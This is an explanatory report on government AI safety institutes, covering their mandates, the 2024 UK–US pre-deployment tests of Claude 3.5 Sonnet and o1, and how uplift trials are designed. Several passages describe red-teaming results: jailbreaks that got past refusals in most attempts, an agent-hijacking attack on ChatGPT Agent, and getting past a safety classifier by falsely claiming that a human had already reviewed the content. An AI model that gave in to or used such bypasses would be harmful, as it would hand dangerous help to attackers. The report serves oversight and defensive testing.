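# AI safety institutes as intermediaries between governments and AI developers

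## What AI safety institutes are and two ways to check an AI system

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and by the autumn of 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had similar bodies. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before public release, and also do research, write technical guidance and work with their counterparts abroad. Most have no power to order developers to do anything. They act as intermediaries between governments, which want to know what the newest models can do, and the few companies that own those models and mostly decide who may examine them.

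The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, and not only for systems beyond human ability. NASA has been rewording its public pages to match, and *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) cites Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 as the reason in a later update.

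### Why governments founded them

British ministers thought they knew too little about advanced AI, which was developing quickly. In April 2023 they announced a taskforce on it with an initial £100 million. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, they turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States, Singapore and the AI company Google DeepMind among the institute's partners.

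The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the fullest statement of the reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers put before Parliament. Only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, and most of the testing took place inside the companies that built them. Those companies followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. The department argued that only a state can run some tests, because judging whether a model would help someone attack the country requires secret knowledge. Developers also had no clear channel for reporting their findings to the government, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The department hoped that the institute might become a "trusted intermediary" for such information. The institute's overall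 mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI.

In the United States, President Biden gave the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement laboratory. NIST published the new institute's strategy in May 2024. It started from the premise that AI safety depends on science, but said that the field lacked standardised metrics and that testing methods were underdeveloped.

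*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gave the name "first wave" to the British, American and Japanese institutes, which all took shape around the Bletchley summit. The three were technical organisations inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The British AI minister wrote in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the UK institute had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

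### What they do and what they lack

The institutes' main work is testing. Testers usually begin with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. They then measure how much a model helps with those steps and how well its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, stop it from giving harmful help. The British institute's founding paper listed four subjects for early tests: abilities useful to criminals and attackers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The American centre's remit, as of late 2026, is narrower. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists the centre's tasks, emphasises "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical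 weapons, and comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries.

This work typically produces a number with an explanation. For instance, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. In 2026 the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use that figure to judge how long it has to prepare before an ability spreads, but no one is required to act on it.

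The institutes' work extends beyond testing. Araujo and colleagues found three functions in all of the first wave: research, standards and cooperation. Research includes tools, such as the UK institute's free testing software, Inspect, and methods, such as the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work on standards mostly means voluntary guidance, such as the US institute's 2024 draft advice on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Cooperation has included international summits, a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a network of institutes that ten countries and the EU agreed on in Seoul in May 2024. The work was unevenly divided from the start. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial results from tests of models, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would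 do no research and development of its own and would rely on others' work.

The institutes lack the powers of a regulator such as a medicines agency, which can refuse a licence, send inspectors into a factory and impose penalties. The British founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not aim to designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The American institute inherited a similar position from its host, NIST. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi told Congress in 2023 that NIST was a "non-regulatory agency" and presented its main work on AI, a framework for managing risk, as voluntary. In late 2026 CAISSI still works through voluntary agreements with developers, and one of its tasks is to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

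The most valuable thing an institute gets from a developer is pre-deployment access, which is access to a model before its public release, when a discovery can still change the product. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and the UK institute cannot legally demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

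### Measuring a model and judging it against a legal duty

Checking an AI system can mean either empirical evaluation or legal validation. Empirical evaluation means running tests on a model to measure what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. Legal validation means deciding whether a developer or a model meets a legal duty, and it must be done by a body whose decisions have legal consequences. AI safety institutes do empirical evaluation. People often confuse the two in public debate, as when a newspaper reports that a government has "approved" a model that its scientists have only tested.

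An evaluator wants to establish a fact about a model, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or whether a user can talk it out of refusing a request. The evidence comes from running the model many times under controlled conditions, often with its safeguards removed to show its underlying ability. An official who validates wants to know whether somebody has complied with a duty, and needs the text of that duty to begin. The evidence is mostly documents, such as risk assessments, technical descriptions, incident reports, and records of who decided what and when. It may also include test results. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists state-of-the-art evaluation of models among the duties of their makers. An evaluation can therefore serve as evidence in a legal decision, but a certificate of compliance is poor evidence of what a model can do.

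Evaluation and legal validation also differ in who has the authority to decide. Evaluators decide what the result is and how much confidence it deserves, but they leave what to do about it to others, usually the developer. In legal validation, a public authority issues a ruling, which the developer can normally contest in court.

It is less obvious what it means to fail an evaluation. The British founding paper says that evaluations are not pass/fail tests, while Araujo and colleagues call them tests that should lead to predefined actions depending on whether a model passes. The two descriptions are compatible if the measurement is kept separate from the threshold, which is the test result at which a model is treated differently, for example by earlier government review. Someone has to choose the threshold and attach a consequence to it, whether a company in its own safety policy or a government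 by decree. The United States government did this in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which created the category of "covered frontier model" for models that the government designates because their cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Failure in legal validation doesn't need a separately chosen consequence, since the law that sets the duty normally sets the penalty too.

When a new model makes an old test too easy, a team can write a harder one in weeks. Laws take longer by design, because those who must obey them need notice and a say in what they require. The EU began designing its AI rules in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and launched its AI Office in early 2024. The AI Act's requirements phase in over about three years.

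Each method can fail in its own way. Evaluators can miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too little time, so a poor score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The British founding paper acknowledged this risk, and also that tests may never be able to assure anyone that safeguards work. According to Araujo and colleagues, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, also objected that developers can game the tests and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Tabassi told Congress that measures of accuracy are not enough to decide whether deploying a system is warranted, because the tolerable rate of error depends on what people use it for.

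Legal validation fails when a system is dangerous even though its paperwork is in order, when a new kind of system falls outside definitions written years before, or when the state cannot tell whether anyone is complying. Narayan's example of the last of these is the laws Parliament passed to protect children in the mills. They achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them, and in 1833 it appointed its first factory inspectors, four for thousands of mills.

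### One invented model on both routes

Suppose a company called Northgate has trained a model called Heron and wants to release it in six weeks. The company, the model and all the numbers are made up.

Northgate gives a safety institute access to Heron under a voluntary agreement. The testers write a threat model in which a criminal with modest programming skills wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. He must find a weakness in the network, write code that exploits it, move from machine to machine and encrypt the files. The testers expect Heron to help most with writing the code. They build a copy of a hospital network and recruit eighty people with about the right level of skill. Forty use Heron with its safeguards switched off, and forty use search engines and older software. Fourteen people (35 per cent) break in with Heron, compared with six (15 per cent) without it.

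The difference, 20 percentage points, is Heron's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Because the groups are so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 38, so Heron might be nearly harmless in this respect or seriously dangerous. A second team attacks the safeguards. Heron refuses almost every direct request, but after two days the team finds a wording that usually gets past the refusals. The institute reports all this to Northgate, which adds a filter and releases Heron on the planned day. Some of the testers would have liked another month, but they have no way to get it.

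Even with a threshold, the decision would not have been simple. If a government had promised an early review of any model with an uplift above 15 points, Heron's best estimate would be above the threshold, but much of its margin of error would be below it. Officials would have to choose between acting on the estimate and waiting for firmer proof. More testing would narrow the margin, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

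A regulator could also check Heron through the law. Suppose a statute requires developers, before releasing a model, to assess the risk of serious cyberattacks, take measures in proportion to that risk and keep a record of both. The regulator's lawyers first establish that the statute covers Heron, then demand the record, which Northgate must hand over. They find that Northgate finished its assessment nine days after the release, which breaches the statute regardless of what Heron can do. The regulator imposes a fine, and Northgate argues that an earlier draft of the assessment should count. A court rules a year later, after Northgate has replaced Heron with a stronger model.

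If Northgate had finished on time, recorded the 20 points of uplift and added its filter, Heron might well have been lawful but just as useful to the criminal. A developer with a weak model and late paperwork would still have broken the law. The two verdicts can therefore differ in either direction. The word "proportion" in the imaginary statute connects them, because the regulator could not decide whether the filter was enough without knowing how large the risk was and how much the filter reduced it. To find out, it would need people who can do what the institute did.

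### Five bodies compared

The table shows the formal position of five of these bodies. The British and American rows give the position as of late 2026, after the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The other rows are based on the comparison Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024.

| Body | Legal basis | Host | Powers over developers | Position in |
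|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Government policy; no statutory right to test models | Cabinet Office | None; developers grant access voluntarily | Late 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | Founded on a president's direction; voluntary agreements with developers | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None of its own; unclassified tests, voluntary standards | Late 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | The AI Act | European Commission | Enforcement of the Act | October 2024 |
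| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None; surveys, study of test methods, guidelines | October 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Government designation of an existing body | The centre itself | None; research | October 2024 |

Araujo and colleagues found that the EU AI Office is the only AI safety institute with an explicit link to a regulatory process. Its daily work resembles that of the other institutes, since it has a unit for AI safety, takes part in the international network and evaluates general-purpose models as one of its main activities.

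### Why most institutes began with measurement

The simplest reason is that there was nothing to validate against. In 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had a statute that put safety duties on the makers of advanced models, and the British founding paper presented the institute's research as groundwork for rules that might come later. The United States still had no such statute in September 2026, when the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was working on a framework for AI. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that under voluntary transparency companies decide how much to disclose.

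Measurement was also immature, which matters to lawmakers because a rule limiting how much uplift a model may give has no practical effect until people agree on how to measure uplift. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, quoted by Araujo and colleagues, NIST said that shared testing methods supply the metrics needed to define what counts as an effective remedy. It warned that some methods were not yet ready for standardisation, including red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Methods have since improved, but slowly. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

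AI safety institutes also depend on developers for access to their models. A company that hands over an unreleased model exposes its trade secrets and risks bad news shortly before a launch. It will do so more readily for scientists than for an authority that can fine it, which Araujo and colleagues give as a reason to leave regulation to other agencies. They add that companies may cooperate partly because they expect harsher measures if they don't. If so, voluntary access depends on someone other than the institutes keeping that threat credible. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that companies were failing to give the UK institute the access they had promised, which the institute denied.

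Critics fear instead that officials who depend on a company's goodwill will go easy on it, and that a friendly voluntary arrangement will weaken support for legislation. Araujo and colleagues take the worry seriously and concede that an agency with both expertise and powers might write better rules. They cite no case in which closeness to industry softened a finding, though there were few published findings in 2024. Even so, officials clearly have an incentive to be lenient, and it gets stronger as access becomes scarcer.

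Measurement also had the advantage of speed. Britain opened its institute about seven months after announcing a taskforce, and didn't need an act of Parliament to do it. Araujo and colleagues argue that staying small, expert and free of regulatory procedure helped the first institutes keep up with the technology. A body that imposes penalties has to take time to be fair and consistent, and it attracts lobbying that a testing laboratory can mostly avoid.

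These were good reasons in 2023, but none of them shows that measurement is enough, and the British government has begun to consider legislation as well. Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes plans to use a cyber security bill to consider how the authorities should learn of serious AI incidents and near misses. A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described an institute that could test only what the companies agreed to share.

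## The first government tests of unreleased models, 2024

In the autumn of 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two commercial models before their release. One was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic. The other was o1, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The institutes published detailed reports on both, so readers can follow a voluntary test from the agreement behind it to the model's release.

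### The agreements

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the British institute (UK AISI) examine their newest models early. In April 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. On 29 August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.

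Under the memoranda described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute receives major new models before and after their public release. It and the companies jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

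NIST announced no minimum testing period, confidentiality terms or publication rule, but the two tests give some idea of what happened in practice. The institutes had each model for what they called a limited period and gave their initial findings to the developer before the release. The report on Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model did, and the report on o1 after 13 days. The UK institute published nothing from its biology tests of either model. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explained that its results often contain sensitive material.

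The institutes supplied measurements, but the developers remained free to release their models whatever the tests found. OpenAI set its own rule for deploying o1. Under the scorecard that OpenAI (2024) published with the model, the company could deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, rated "medium" or lower on OpenAI's own scale.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes ran separate tests of Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared it with three models already available to the public: the previous Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. They wanted to see whether the new model would add to the abilities people could already get from public models.

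Some tests consisted of questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task step by step until it succeeded or reached the step limit. Experts also watched the model at work, and red-teamers attacked its safeguards. Before each full run, staff tried the model on practice tasks, read the logs and fixed any prompt or tool that was limiting its performance.

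The biology results depended partly on which tools the model could use. American testers used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical laboratory work on which PhD-level experts had also been scored. Sonnet did worse than the experts at planning molecular cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it could run bioinformatics software, which the experts had also been free to use, but fell well short without it. None of the questions concerned weapons, and the testers wrote that uplift studies in a real laboratory would reveal more about danger than multiple-choice questions can.

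For the cyber tests, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. The UK institute took 15 of its 47 challenges from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, which made those 32 less likely to be in Sonnet's training data. Experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, since a real attacker can also try again. Sonnet passed 90 per cent of the challenges suited to a technically minded beginner. At the "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), it passed 36 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the best comparison model.

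That gap is weak evidence of progress, because it amounts to one challenge out of only 14 at the apprentice level. On the American set of 40 public challenges, Sonnet passed 13 and the best comparison model passed 14. These results suggest that the upgrade changed little in this domain. The UK institute also tested what the model could do with a human partner. When Sonnet got stuck, a tester gave it a hint or corrected a step, to find the least help it needed to finish.

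The clearest finding was that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, usually overcame the safeguards. The American team found that variants of publicly known jailbreaks worked for most harmful requests in every category it tried. The British team reused, unchanged, an attack it had built for the previous Sonnet. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied with 78 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent within five. A simple template raised its compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13 to 84 per cent.

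Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which limits their value to a criminal. The British team therefore tested Sonnet on difficult science questions with and without the team's main jailbreak, and the score stayed at about 60 per cent. The team concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

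In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as showing whether a system was "safe or appropriate for release", and called their findings preliminary and partial. Real users would have more time and would probably discover better techniques for getting work out of the model and defeating its safeguards. The testers had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a bigger budget might have revealed more ability. They had also tuned their agents to the two versions of Sonnet, which reduced the risk of missing a dangerous improvement but made comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair.

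### OpenAI's o1

The test of o1 covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes received a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, and staff had to adjust their agents to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and made no claims about versions other than the one they tested.

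More American government agencies took part this time. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The institutes found that o1 mostly performed about as well as the comparison models, which now included the upgraded Sonnet, except in cryptography, where it did better. On the American set of 40 challenges, o1 passed 18, including three in cryptography that no other model passed, while the best comparison model passed 14. The upgraded Sonnet did better than o1 in the British cyber tests, although the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

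In the biology tests, the testers asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer, which raised its score to the level of the human experts. They also removed the answer options from some of the sequence questions, and most scores fell, presumably because a model can often reach the right option by ruling out the others. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 when the correct answer was 379. The UK institute said it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

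The table gives the main figures from the technical reports and from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Sonnet, November 2024 | Best comparison model | o1, December 2024 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Beginner cyber challenges (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
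| Apprentice cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the row on improving a machine-learning model, 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means the best improvement humans had achieved. The technical report's overview gives o1's apprentice score as 46 per cent, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36 per cent.

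These figures are too old to be a guide to current models. By April 2026 the UK institute was reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described other governments as keen to learn from that evaluation.

### How far the setup changes a score

The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the first test and a comparison model in the second, and its scores differed. It passed 36 per cent of the apprentice challenges in November and 46 per cent in December, but this was only one more success, and the set had shrunk from 14 challenges to 13. At improving machine-learning models it scored 57 per cent in November, while no comparison model scored above 49 per cent in December. That drop is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it. Still, a reader comparing the two reports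 might think that the model had become better at hacking and worse at research within a month.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes studied this problem in its first joint exercise, described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

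The three teams' results on a school mathematics benchmark at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

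The gap was wider on a test of reading comprehension that included unanswerable questions, and it was not caused by a coding error. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which showed it a few worked examples, and 73.3 for the British team, which showed it none. All three are legitimate ways to run the test, but if a government had set a threshold at 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American team's test.

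Only the American team ran a third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American testers had written their worked examples in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The network's members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, which is a practical reason for having a network.

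These results suggest that, in the Sonnet and o1 figures, a difference of a few points between two models means little unless the same team tested both in the same way, and even then the setup may suit one of them better. Large effects are more robust. A different prompt format is unlikely to explain a jailbreak that works on 78 per cent of harmful requests at the first attempt. A law that attached a penalty to a score would need to specify the setup in detail, and in 2024 the institutes were only beginning to agree on one. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and, according to NIST, has published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation.

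### What the developers did with the findings

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint test. NIST's summaries mention no changes by either company in response, so it is unclear whether the tests affected the models. Anthropic had the initial findings before Sonnet's launch, yet the institutes reported in November that they could routinely get around the model's safeguards.

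The evidence of fixes comes from the following year, when both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's testers at first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

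The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response to different reports, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could examine one layer of protection at a time.

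Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of tests on the company's classifiers, filters meant to detect jailbreaks. Government testers found that they could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised a harmful exchange so well that the company redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of just blocking that one attack.

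Both accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing responsible, but they are fairly credible because they describe embarrassing weaknesses in some detail and the institutes endorsed them. UK AISI directed its readers to the two posts, and NIST described the improvements in them as a result of the American centre's work. The posts also show how much the testers' access had grown since 2024. They now had models with the safeguards removed, unreleased prototype filters, and internal information such as the classifiers' scores and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

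### From two agreements to dozens of tests

In May 2026 the American centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The 2024 announcement had referred to safe and trustworthy AI, whereas the 2026 one emphasised national security and international competition. Participation remained voluntary, and developers now frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government could take part.

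British testing also expanded. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Davies, a computer scientist there, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix the problems and then report back. But access that depends on goodwill can stop, and British access was interrupted in 2026.

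As testing grew, the public could see less of it, at least in the United States. The 2024 reports were public and included error bars and admissions of faulty data. By November 2026, the American centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which the non-binding agreements left it free to do.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

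The best-known critique of voluntary testing predates both joint tests. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, argued under the heading "Testing without teeth" that firms were setting the terms of their own examination. Its *Safety first?* (2024) cited recent reports that three of the four major developers had broken promises of access. Where a company did grant access, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and read its replies. They could not inspect its training data. Above all, the institutes had no power to block a release or attach conditions to one. The think tank compared this to testing new drugs by standards that the manufacturer alone had set.

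They also worried that a company might submit one version of a model and sell another, since even small changes can override a model's safety features. A similar problem arose with o1. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the public version's protections and was unusually bad at using tools, and they could make no claims about any other version. There is no sign that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone, and the institutes disclosed the problem themselves. But nobody had the authority to insist on a test of the finished product.

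The Ada Lovelace Institute's later report, *Under the radar?* (2024), concluded more broadly that evaluations cannot establish safety on their own, and that governments should combine them with codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release. It proposed legislation in Britain that would let the UK institute and sector regulators compel access to models, training data and documents, and keep unsafe products off the market. The report estimated that such a system would cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that an industry levy could help pay for it.

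Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can argue that, because no law compelled access in 2024, testers would probably have had none without it. The later fixes also depended on help that is harder to require by law than handing over a model, such as having engineers meet the testers every week, explain how the filters work and build special versions for them to attack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that companies also benefit from the state's secret knowledge, but warns that they could face overlapping and confusing tests if every government develops its own standards.

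The 2025 fixes are evidence against the think tank's strongest claim, that testing is meaningless without the power to block a release. American officials made ChatGPT Agent's users safer by finding two flaws, and they didn't have to threaten anyone. But in these cases the company wanted what the testers wanted, since no developer benefits from a product that strangers can hijack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a finding that delayed a launch or lost it a customer. The voluntary system can get flaws repaired when the repair is easy, but there is much less evidence about what happens when the only remedy is to delay a release.

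The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the think tank is asking for two separate powers, one to block releases and one to compel access to models. A regulator needs a dependable measure of danger to block a release fairly, and the network's exercise showed how much a score could depend on the team that produced it. Compelling access requires no such measure, since it would only ensure that testers saw the right version for long enough, and it need not end the weekly meetings. The defenders' best arguments therefore apply to the power to block, and they give little reason to leave access to the companies' discretion.

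British governments have considered at least part of this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a planned bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute renewed its case for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute also praised the UK institute's technical capacity as world-class. A month later, Britain had still not announced any mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

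## Turning the fear of AI-assisted weapons into a test

In their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers wrote that multiple-choice questions reveal less about danger than studies of what people can do in a real laboratory with a model's help. Governments want such studies mainly because they fear that an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators can't test that fear directly, because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical and "help" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to supervising the work. They therefore narrow the fear, step by step, to a question an experiment can answer.

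The American centre, now called CAISSI, released draft guidance on these experiments on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it as an initial public draft, SP 2400-801. "SI" means AI. The public can still comment, so the recommendations may change. A broader draft for developers, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), reached its second round of comments in January 2025. Neither draft requires companies to measure uplift. Evaluators were already measuring it before the newer draft appeared, and their published work shows how.

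### From a threat model to a harmless task

A threat model for weapons has to specify the attacker's money, equipment and training, because these details change the test. A student working alone might need help with almost everything, while a trained virologist might need help with a single hard problem. An AI model could help one of them a great deal and the other hardly at all, so a trial with novices is weak evidence about experts.

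Evaluators then look for the stage of the work where AI might help. In biology, they often focus on practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains that states can hold back nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological threats start from substances that are abundant in nature, so the skill to carry out complicated laboratory procedures is one of the main barriers for a novice. A language model might supply some of that skill by writing instructions or explaining why an experiment failed.

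The next step is to find a harmless task that demands similar skills. If evaluators believe novices mostly fail at keeping samples sterile and working out what went wrong, they can ask volunteers to make a safe laboratory bacterium glow, which is a common teaching exercise. A task closer to weapons work would be more informative, but also more dangerous to run and to describe in public. The UK institute (UK AISI) keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret for this reason.

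Some volunteers would succeed with an ordinary search engine, so the trial also needs a comparison group. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from the international network of institutes, calls this baseline the "status quo" and gives internet access as an example. But the status quo keeps changing. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so a comparison group without any AI is increasingly unrealistic.

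One alternative is to compare a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design on a task unrelated to weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

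The choice of comparison can determine whether a model triggers a review. Suppose a government reviews every model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points over the best model already on sale. Five releases in a row that each added 8 points would all escape review, although together they added 40. If the government compared each model with a search engine instead, the second release would trigger a review. A developer about to launch a model needs to know how much that release would add, but a government deciding how well to protect the country needs to know the total increase.

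Finally, evaluators have to define success before the trial begins, since otherwise they could pick whichever outcome suited them. A pass or fail result is easy to understand, but if the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes it, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that gets people most of the way. Counting completed stages recovers some of that information. It also helps if the graders don't know who had the model.

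### A trial with a hundred novices

In a hypothetical trial with invented numbers, an institute recruits 100 adults without laboratory training and gives them two weeks to make the bacterium glow. A computer randomly assigns 50 to use the internet without AI, and the other 50 to use both the internet and a new model with its safeguards off. Random assignment matters because people who chose to use the model might also be more motivated or better at science. Ten people succeed without the model and 16 with it.

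The success rates are 20 and 32 per cent, so the estimated uplift is 12 percentage points. To find out how far chance might have shifted that estimate, the evaluators calculate its standard error:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.087

The standard error is 8.7 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 17 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction, from about −5 to 29. The result is therefore consistent with anything from the model slightly hindering people to it more than doubling their chance of success.

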